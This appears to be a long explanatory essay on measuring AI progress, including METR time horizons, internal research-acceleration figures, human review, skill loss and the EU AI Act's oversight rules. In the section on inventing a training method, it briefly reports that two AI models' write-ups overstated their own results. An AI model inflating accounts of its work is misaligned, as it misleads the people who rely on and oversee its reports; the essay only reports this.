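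Hours don't measure difficulty evenly, even though they look like a more natural unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time is an equal step for a model. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models made their later gains in the harder range, but they crossed the easier one mainly in 2023 and 2024, so their horizons probably exaggerate the progress of those years.

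Few tasks are long enough to test the latest models. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the earlier suite, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models, so one or two lucky successes could noticeably change a model's estimated time horizon. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR altered the data as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. In April 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that METR's chart, which it called the most famous in AI, might soon be obsolete.

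Some tasks may also have been in the models' training data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the source of most of the original suite, had public solutions. METR counted about 15% of the tasks in the later suite as public. Excluding them changed most models' horizons by no more than a tenth, but cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to a little over 7. Most of that drop came from a handful of AI research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mainly illustrates how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

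The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. A systematic error in the times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR had overestimated every task's length by half, all the horizons would be too long by half, but they would still double just as often. An error that grew with task length would distort the trend. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the chart would understate recent progress.

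The choice of subjects is harder to correct. Three of Epoch AI's four measures lean towards programming and mathematics, the subjects that suit RL best. *How to game the METR plot* adds that METR's tasks draw heavily on cybersecurity and machine learning, which companies already train for. Test makers also tend to write new benchmarks for things models have just begun to do. An index built from such tests can rise quickly while abilities that nobody tests, or that companies don't train, improve much less.

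### Whether general capability has stopped rising

These weaknesses weaken the case for acceleration more than the case that progress continues. If successive models were equally capable, they would get about the same score on any sensible scale, however its units were spaced, but newer models have scored higher. Even the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is more than double the horizon METR first reported for GPT-5 six months earlier. METR revised its suite in between, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide. On WeirdML V2, the one measure that showed no acceleration, models kept improving at the old rate.

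As measured by these tests, general capability did not plateau in 2025 or 2026. It very probably rose faster after reasoning models appeared than before. The evidence that progress sped up again in 2026 is weaker and comes mostly from one company.

It is still unclear whether models are getting better at work that depends on judgement. METR found that models were poor at designing evaluations in November 2026, but a single result can't show whether they were improving. Measuring a trend would require giving the same task to several generations of models, with the same judges and standard, and nobody has yet published a long enough series of such tests.

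## Whether test results carry over to real work

By late 2026 sceptics could no longer convincingly argue that models had stopped improving on good tests. The more modest claim that models' usefulness in ordinary work rises more slowly than their test scores has held up better. Test makers prefer self-contained tasks with a clear result, while employees get requests that are vague, depend on what colleagues know, and are sometimes incoherent.

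### Why a capable model can still be unreliable

In December 2024, Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl distinguished models' usefulness from their capability. One reason they gave was the "capability-reliability gap", the difference between being able to do a task and doing it dependably enough to need no supervision. In the passage Willison quoted, they added that the methods for making a model more reliable often depend on the application and differ from those that make it more capable. But they also noticed that reasoning models seemed more reliable, so they didn't treat the gap as fixed.

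The gap matters more as jobs get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On a test of single steps, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy is less than one percentage point, which few benchmarks could detect. But the same improvement turns an agent that usually fails at a 100-step job into one that usually succeeds. Usefulness can therefore stay low for years while errors become rarer, and then rise quickly. How rare the errors must become depends on the job. A payment program that runs correctly on 99% of nights still fails three or four times a year, which may be too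 often for the suppliers it pays.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never fixes them. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine of every ten mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and fixes none. Failures also cluster more than they would if errors were independent. In that case, the job length at which an agent succeeds half the time would be only about three times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For GPT-5, METR measured these lengths at 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of more than five. A model must therefore fail some short tasks even though it can complete much longer ones, so a firm can't make its agents reliable just by giving them smaller jobs.

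### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam tried to measure how far AI's performance on real work lags behind its test results. He used the scores of OpenAI's and Google's models on Epoch AI's capability index to estimate their time horizons on METR's tasks. He then compared these estimates with horizons for research tasks that the companies' staff had given to AI. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the scenario *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's internal horizon.

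Naam also estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which makes those about 12 and 9 minutes. A researcher who wants four tasks in five done properly could then delegate only tasks of up to about ten minutes.

In *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Agents still needed a good deal of steering, and a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also announced in the document that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled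 researcher a few days. An agent can sometimes finish a task of several days and still fail many shorter ones.

The success rates in OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) count only tasks that agents completed without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), a news report, gives October rates of 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for those that would take four to eight hours.

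In its safety report on *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

### Whether Naam's comparison matches like with like

Part of the difference comes from how Naam built the comparison. His benchmark horizons were converted from another index rather than measured directly. METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then, and 26.7 hours is well above that limit. Cotra adds that METR more often has to guess how long its longest tasks would take a human.

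The two sides may also measure human time differently. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), METR timed people who were new to the task. An OpenAI engineer who works with the same code every day would probably be faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an engineer, a job that METR would count as five hours might count as one or two at OpenAI, and the internal horizon would look shorter even if the agent did equally well.

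Using an 80% success threshold makes the comparison especially sensitive to impossible tasks. The model in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 33 minutes. Suppose 15% of real requests are impossible for anyone, perhaps because a file is missing or the instructions contradict each other. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones.

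| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Every task is possible | 4 hours | 33 minutes |
| 15% of tasks are impossible | 2 hours 24 minutes | under 5 minutes |

The model is the same in both rows, but its 80% horizon has shrunk to about a seventh. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon at all. Unlike a research laboratory, a benchmark's makers can remove impossible tasks when they find them. Critics raised this point, and Naam later added a reply to his essay. Nobody outside the companies knows how many requests were impossible, so nobody can say how much of the factor of 33 comes from them.

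Comparing horizons at 50% success avoids much of this problem and needs no conversion from another index. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for October gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours. The horizon was therefore shorter on real research at OpenAI than on METR's tasks, even though OpenAI's researchers were using newer models.

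The two sides of the comparison aren't equivalent, so 33 doesn't measure how wrong METR's figures are. But Naam is mainly criticizing forecasters who assume that a model with a given horizon on tests will have the same horizon in a laboratory. The comparison is fair against them, because missing files and unclear requests are part of a researcher's work.

### Whether the internal horizons are growing

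OpenAI also published success rates for March, calculated with the same method as October's. The last two rows of this table come from drawing a curve through each month's two success rates, treating all tasks in one group as 2.8 hours long and all tasks in the other as 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
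| Estimated 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam similarly found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts predicted. This pattern is also consistent with the capability-reliability gap, in which agents complete more of the long tasks but still fail many short ones.

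The 80% figures are fragile because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to. If October's success rate on the shorter tasks had been 48% instead of 46%, the 80% estimate would be 26 minutes rather than 16. The 50% horizon would change much less, to about two and a half hours.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could change the success rate even if the agents did not improve. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If these were the only two kinds of work and the agents never improved at either, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 40% of tasks would still raise overall success from 30% to 47%. In its September report, OpenAI found a notable increase in monitoring between January and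 August. It also found that researchers were delegating more high-level work, which should have lowered the success rate, so the true improvement could be smaller or larger than the published one.

Anthropic's figures also rose. The Rundown AI's news report *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an Anthropic index in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the index measures something different from OpenAI's success rate. It also relies partly on Claude's own ratings, but generous ratings alone can't explain so large a rise unless the way the work was rated changed.

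### Inventing a training method and solving open problems

Most tasks in these figures are parts of a project that somebody else planned. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a project's central idea. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%.

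Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so someone still needed to examine the experiments themselves.

Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their results can't show whether models had become better at inventing one. Even with that exposure, they did not reproduce the method's full benefit. The test covered a single invention, and a model might do better on another.

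There are signs of change in this kind of work too. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement, according to The Rundown AI. They said that people had come up with the ideas they sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Mathematics is the best counterexample to the sceptical case. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two results. In August, an unreleased Claude model proved that more than 66% of certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places all of them. The best previous proof covered about 42%. In September, about ten thousand agents running an OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break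 down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid.

OpenAI then said that the same model had resolved more than 100 further open problems, across most areas of mathematics.

Nobody had solved these problems, so no model could have memorised the answers. They were also part of the field's real work, and among the hardest of it. It is therefore no longer reasonable to claim that AI's gains exist only on tests.

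But these successes don't require a reliable agent. A proof has to be found only once, and a computer can check it. If each of ten thousand independent attempts had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and the failures would only use computing power. The payment program, by contrast, has to work every night, and its failures cost money. Even in mathematics, individual results can be wrong. OpenAI released a collection of its model's results on 6 October, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

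How well agents do also depends on who chooses the goal. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make useful progress. Within weeks the agents had written more research notes, drafts and proofs in optimization theory and physical science than the two researchers could review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Some of this work came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that achieved only 15% of the gain in Epoch AI's test. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents could work wherever progress was possible, while Epoch AI's had to match one particular result, which is closer to what an employer usually needs.

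### What businesses report

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share that had not risen since the previous survey. Of all the evidence on usefulness, this looks most like a real plateau, but it is a crude measure. A company whose gains grow from 1% of profit to 10% answers "yes" both times, and one that passes its savings from AI on to customers may answer "no". The flat share is fairly good evidence that the benefits have not been spreading to more companies, but weak evidence of how large they are where they exist.

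In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. These people help build the agents and have unusually good access to them. EconoTimes reports that in October the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Few companies would spend that much on an ordinary employee's tools. Many companies also have not given agents the data and permissions they would need, as with the wholesaler whose models could not open the suppliers' accounts.

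### A lower level or a flat trend

There is strong evidence that AI is less useful than the tests suggest. People often cite this evidence to argue that AI has stopped becoming more useful, but it concerns how useful AI is, not whether that is changing. If AI's horizon were one thirty-third as long on real work as on the benchmark, and both grew at the same rate, real work would be about five doublings behind. With a doubling time of four to seven months, employers would get the performance that tests show today in roughly two to three years.

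Naam argues that the delay is growing, and at 80% success he is probably right. But he still expects very rapid progress by the standards of most technologies, and in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

In AI research, usefulness had not reached a plateau by late 2026. Agents were completing more long tasks without help, although part of the measured gain may come from a change in the tasks. They had improved much less at working as reliably as a firm would need before it stopped supervising them. Across business as a whole, the share of companies that see any effect on profit had levelled off, even though the models were still improving.

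## What people add when they review and understand AI work

AI agents still fail at many short tasks, so firms keep people to approve the agents' actions, check the results, understand the work or take over. Researchers have tested several of these roles experimentally, and in some tests the person made the result worse.

### Two arguments from the 1980s

The case for working understanding is older than language models. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers' main product is their working understanding of how the program solves the problem, which he called a theory, rather than the program text. He doubted that documents could pass this understanding on. In one of his cases, a team took over another team's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The new team had the full text, long written explanations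 and advice from the original programmers, but still proposed patches that would have ruined the design. The original team saw the problem at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure.

Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program can keep running, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. If an agent wrote the payment program and nobody at the firm studied it, the program would be dead in this sense from its first day. But Naur wrote about human teams and drew on only a few cases, so his essay can't settle whether an AI could hold the theory instead.

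Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant leaves its operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but removes the daily practice that would keep them good at taking over. They therefore need more training than operators who run a plant by hand. Bainbridge also noted that many operators of the time had learned the work before automation, so plants were relying on skills the next generation would not have.

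Bainbridge also argued that if a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people can, an operator can't verify each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

### When a reviewer improves the result

Experiments on people working with AI mostly support this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, a small but statistically significant difference.

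That average combines opposite results. Combining people and AI tended to help when the people were better at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. In a test of identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, concludes that people who are bad at a task are also bad at supervising it.

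Suppose an AI answers supplier queries, and a reviewer rejects some of the answers and writes replacements. A reviewer who doesn't really understand the accounts rejects 50% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and gets 60% of the replacements right. A reviewer who knows the accounts well rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, and gets 90% of the replacements right.

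| Correct answers from the AI alone | After the reviewer who can't follow the accounts | After the reviewer who knows them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76.2% | 91.5% |
| 90% | 89.4% | 97.0% |
| 98% | 94.7% | 99.2% |

When the AI gets 90 answers in 100 right, the first reviewer corrects three wrong answers but changes between three and four right answers to wrong ones. At 98%, so few errors remain that the same reviewer clearly makes the results worse. The reviewer who knows the accounts helps at every level, though by less as the AI improves. In practice the rates would not stay fixed, because a better AI's remaining errors might be harder to notice.

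The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled had all appeared by June 2023, and few of them used generative AI, so the average is weak evidence about current systems. A later trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), found a much larger gap. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the condition might be. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used a search engine or their other usual sources. Many left out symptoms when they described the case, or did not adopt a correct suggestion. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) and may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were playing patients,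 not professional reviewers, but they did decide the final answer.

Professional training does not remove automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output with too little scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. They diagnosed six cases with advice from GPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. Half the doctors received sound advice throughout and scored 85% on average. The others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73%. The trial shows that doctors who had learned about AI's failings still accepted many of its errors, but it can't show how often bad advice does harm in a clinic, because the researchers planted the errors.

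Review also takes time, and the amount of work to review keeps growing. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. By May 2026, the data covered 22,000 developers. Individuals were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than individual output. The data had no control group, and teams that use a lot of AI may also be attempting more. Still, review time and incidents probably would not rise together if reviewers were keeping up with the extra code.

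### What people learn when an AI does the work

The reviewer who knows the accounts usually learned them by doing the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still learn this way when an AI helps them. They ran the study at Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A random half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

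The programmers who had the assistant scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower than those who coded by hand, a gap of about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about three quarters of those who coded by hand would beat the average AI user. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time, but everyone who had it finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

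The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill the firm would need the morning after the duplicate payments. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
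|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the assistant find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

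The two people with the best scores had also let the AI write their code. They took four and a half minutes longer than the people who delegated everything, partly because they asked questions about what it had written. This is encouraging for a firm that wants both AI-written code and staff who understand it. But the groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the AI. More curious or able programmers may have asked more questions, and they might have scored well anyway.

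OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, but a stronger model wouldn't necessarily change the outcome, because GPT-4o could already do both tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with AI agents, since users don't even have to formulate a question. Participants took the quiz minutes after the work, so the study didn't measure what they remembered a month later.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also describes a repeated pattern in controlled experiments, in which AI improves people's performance while they have it but leaves their later unaided ability the same or lower. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without help, then with help on request, then without help again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase, and people asked more often when help cost them less.

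Outside the laboratory, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those who had reached the rosters of two elite contests. Those contests don't allow AI, so the people who reach them may be those who use it to practise better rather than to avoid practice. This is a correlation, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cautions that nobody has proved that AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies' usage records show how people use AI, but not what they could do without it.

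### Whether experienced people keep their skills

The operators Bainbridge described already had the skill and risked losing it. The nearest recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. They compared the three months before the software was introduced with the three months after, counting only examinations done without it.

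Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of the 648 after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons for caution. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. The study also did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The recorded differences don't explain the drop, however. The later group had more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, and adjusting for such differences made the estimated effect slightly larger. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

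Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. Zhou mentions another study in which people's eyes moved less across the image when the software was on. If the doctors in Poland had picked up the same habit, they might break it faster than they could regain a lost skill, but nobody has tested this.

Patients probably benefit when the software is running. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with such software and 36.7% without it. By a rough calculation, a hospital whose detection rate rose eight percentage points with the software and fell six without it would find adenomas in more examinations overall if it used the software in more than about 43% of them. The loss would matter when the software failed. The Polish centres used an image detector, not a language model, so the result is relevant to AI-written software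 only as evidence about how people behave.

### What understanding did for experienced developers' speed

A programmer who already understands a project may not need much help with it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and each was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the tasks took 19% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

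The developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well. They complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, which is close to what Naur meant by a theory. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues call this analysis of causes speculative, because the trial was too small to separate them. The trial is still a good example of people who could tell which AI work to reject.

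METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a gain in speed, but neither rules out a loss. METR considers the data very weak evidence and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One had avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put others off. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer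 productivity experiment* (2026), reanalysed the data using deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and people, and estimated a gain of about 20%.

The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed may be a more lasting problem. A manager who cuts back on review because everyone feels faster could be acting on the same mistake. Neither trial measured how well people understood the code afterwards.

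### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Under EU law, overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, already involves understanding something about it. According to the amended text of the AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret and reverse its output, and stop it safely. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

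Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, however accurate they are. The required measures vary with a system's risks, autonomy and context, but they don't require the overseer to have a working understanding of the system. An overseer can know when a hiring program tends to go wrong, and overrule it, without being able to change its code.

The article also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed bad advice, so awareness may not help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act concentrates on providers and does too little about two causes of the bias, the design of systems and the conditions in which people use them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses the more basic problem of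 defining when oversight is effective.

Providers don't have to comply yet, because in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. They were delayed partly because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

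### Which roles fail when the person can't follow the work

Approval has the least evidence behind it. None of these experiments tested simply clicking to approve, but the doctors' trial suggests that people will approve a good deal of plausible but wrong work, even in their own field. An approval step can still catch errors that are visible on the screen, such as a total ten times too large, which the finance manager would notice, and that may be reason enough to keep it.

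There is good evidence for human checking when the person is better at the task than the AI, and evidence against it when the person is worse. With an independent test, though, a person can check the work even if the AI is better at the task. An accountant who compares the bank statement with the invoices does not need to understand the AI-written program or be cleverer than the AI, because the bank's record is either consistent with the invoices or not. Where no such test exists, as with a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis, the checker can rely only on their own judgement.

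Shen and Tamkin give fairly good evidence that people gain less working understanding when they delegate to AI. But none of these studies measured how much better a program fares over several years when somebody understands it. The case for that benefit rests on Naur's argument and on the developers in the METR study, who knew their projects well enough to turn down most of what the AI offered.

Taking over from AI requires practice as well as knowledge. A treasurer who has the login and the instructions but has never paid the suppliers by hand may still be slow when they have to do it. Despite their weaknesses, the colonoscopy results suggest that even experts need to work regularly without the tool.

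Newer models have replaced almost all the AI used in these studies, and some findings will become outdated sooner than others. Comparisons of people's and AI's speed or accuracy change whenever the AI improves. As models get better, people will be the weaker partner in more tasks. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found holds, their review will then do harm more often unless they have an independent test. The findings about learning depend more on what the person does. A better assistant leaves people with fewer errors to work through, so they may learn even less, but nobody has repeated Shen and Tamkin's experiment with the agents of late 2026.

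## The argument that better models will make understanding unnecessary

If better models will soon repair AI-made work, people could skip the effort of learning how it functions. The argument often goes unstated, but it has four premises:

- Models will keep improving quickly.
- Later models will be able to repair what today's models produce.
- People can verify results without reading the work.
- People who insist on reading everything will hold up the work.

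If all of this is true, people no longer need to understand most of what AI makes for them. Models were still improving quickly in late 2026, so the dispute is mainly about repair, verification and reading, and about what happens if they stop improving.

### Schluntz on unread code and Graham on debt

Erik Schluntz, who works on coding agents at Anthropic, gave the fullest defence of leaving AI-written code unread in a 2025 talk, transcribed in Sozai's *Vibe coding in prod*. "Vibe coding" is Andrej Karpathy's term for letting AI write a program and forgetting that the code exists. Claude had written all of Schluntz's code for two months after he broke his hand. He pointed to the rapid growth in the length of task AI could do, which had then reached about an hour. A person can still read an hour's worth of code, but nobody who reads all of it will keep up once an agent produces a week's worth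 at a time. Jinks, in *From code writers to system designers and verifiers*, quotes him as predicting that people who demanded to read every line would become the bottleneck within a year or two.

Schluntz compared coding agents to compilers. He said early programmers probably checked the machine instructions that a compiler produced until programs grew too large. He also compared the agents to expert staff. A chief executive who knows little accounting can still spot-check the accountant's figures, and a product manager can try out a feature without reading its code. He argued that programmers should likewise keep their attention on the product and forget the code.

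He made an exception for technical debt, the later cost of shortcuts that leave software hard to change, because only someone who reads the code can detect it. His solution was to confine unread code to "leaf nodes", the features that nothing else depends on, and to have engineers continue to understand the core. In the payment program, a page that displays last month's total is a leaf, while the function that sends the payments is part of the core.

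His main example was a change of 22,000 lines, written largely by Claude, to the code that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. People spent days on the requirements and guiding the model. Most of the change was in leaf nodes, and according to BestHub's *Mastering Vibe Coding*, a summary of the talk, people reviewed the core parts closely. The team also designed stress tests and made the system's inputs and outputs easy for a person to check. The system ran offline, so security was not a concern. Schluntz therefore defended a much narrower practice than giving up on understanding, and he advised people with no technical background not to build a business this way.

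Graham goes further in *Stop worrying about technical debt*. He built the first versions of two companies' products and had spent most of his career trying to prevent technical debt, but by July 2026 he thought it no longer mattered much. In his account, debt used to last because cleaning up code is tedious and always loses out to new features, but agents will do it in the background at any hour. When a new frontier model comes out, he first has it search his company's code for security, performance and quality problems that older models missed. Debt then lasts only until the next model, often a few months. He expects AI to be able to rebuild much of today's code from scratch, with a cleaner design, within six months to a year.

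Graham also makes exceptions. He still thinks carefully about a program's overall architecture at the start, and he warns that neither people nor agents can work on completely tangled code.

Graham is writing about technical debt, which is separate from comprehension debt, although the two often occur together. Comprehension debt is the future difficulty caused by accepting work that nobody involved understands. The payment program could be short and tidy while nobody at the firm knows why it waits thirty seconds for the bank. A new model can explain what the code does, but if an earlier model guessed at thirty seconds and nobody noticed, there may be no record of that. Geoffrey Litt uses the similar term "cognitive debt" for what builds up as a person's idea of the code drifts from the code itself. In a July post about one of Litt's talks, Willison (2026) reports Litt's view that people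 need to understand enough to take part in deciding what comes next.

### Why a coding agent is not a compiler

A programming language's definition settles what each valid statement means, so a compiler's output is right or wrong no matter what the user had in mind. An instruction such as "pay the suppliers every night" has no such definition. It leaves open what to do when the bank is slow to reply, so the agent has to decide. In an ordinary program, a person made that decision and wrote it into the source code, and the compiler only translated it. Programmers can ignore the machine instructions because the source code already contains every decision. If an agent writes the source code and nobody reads it, the program will contain decisions that no person has seen.

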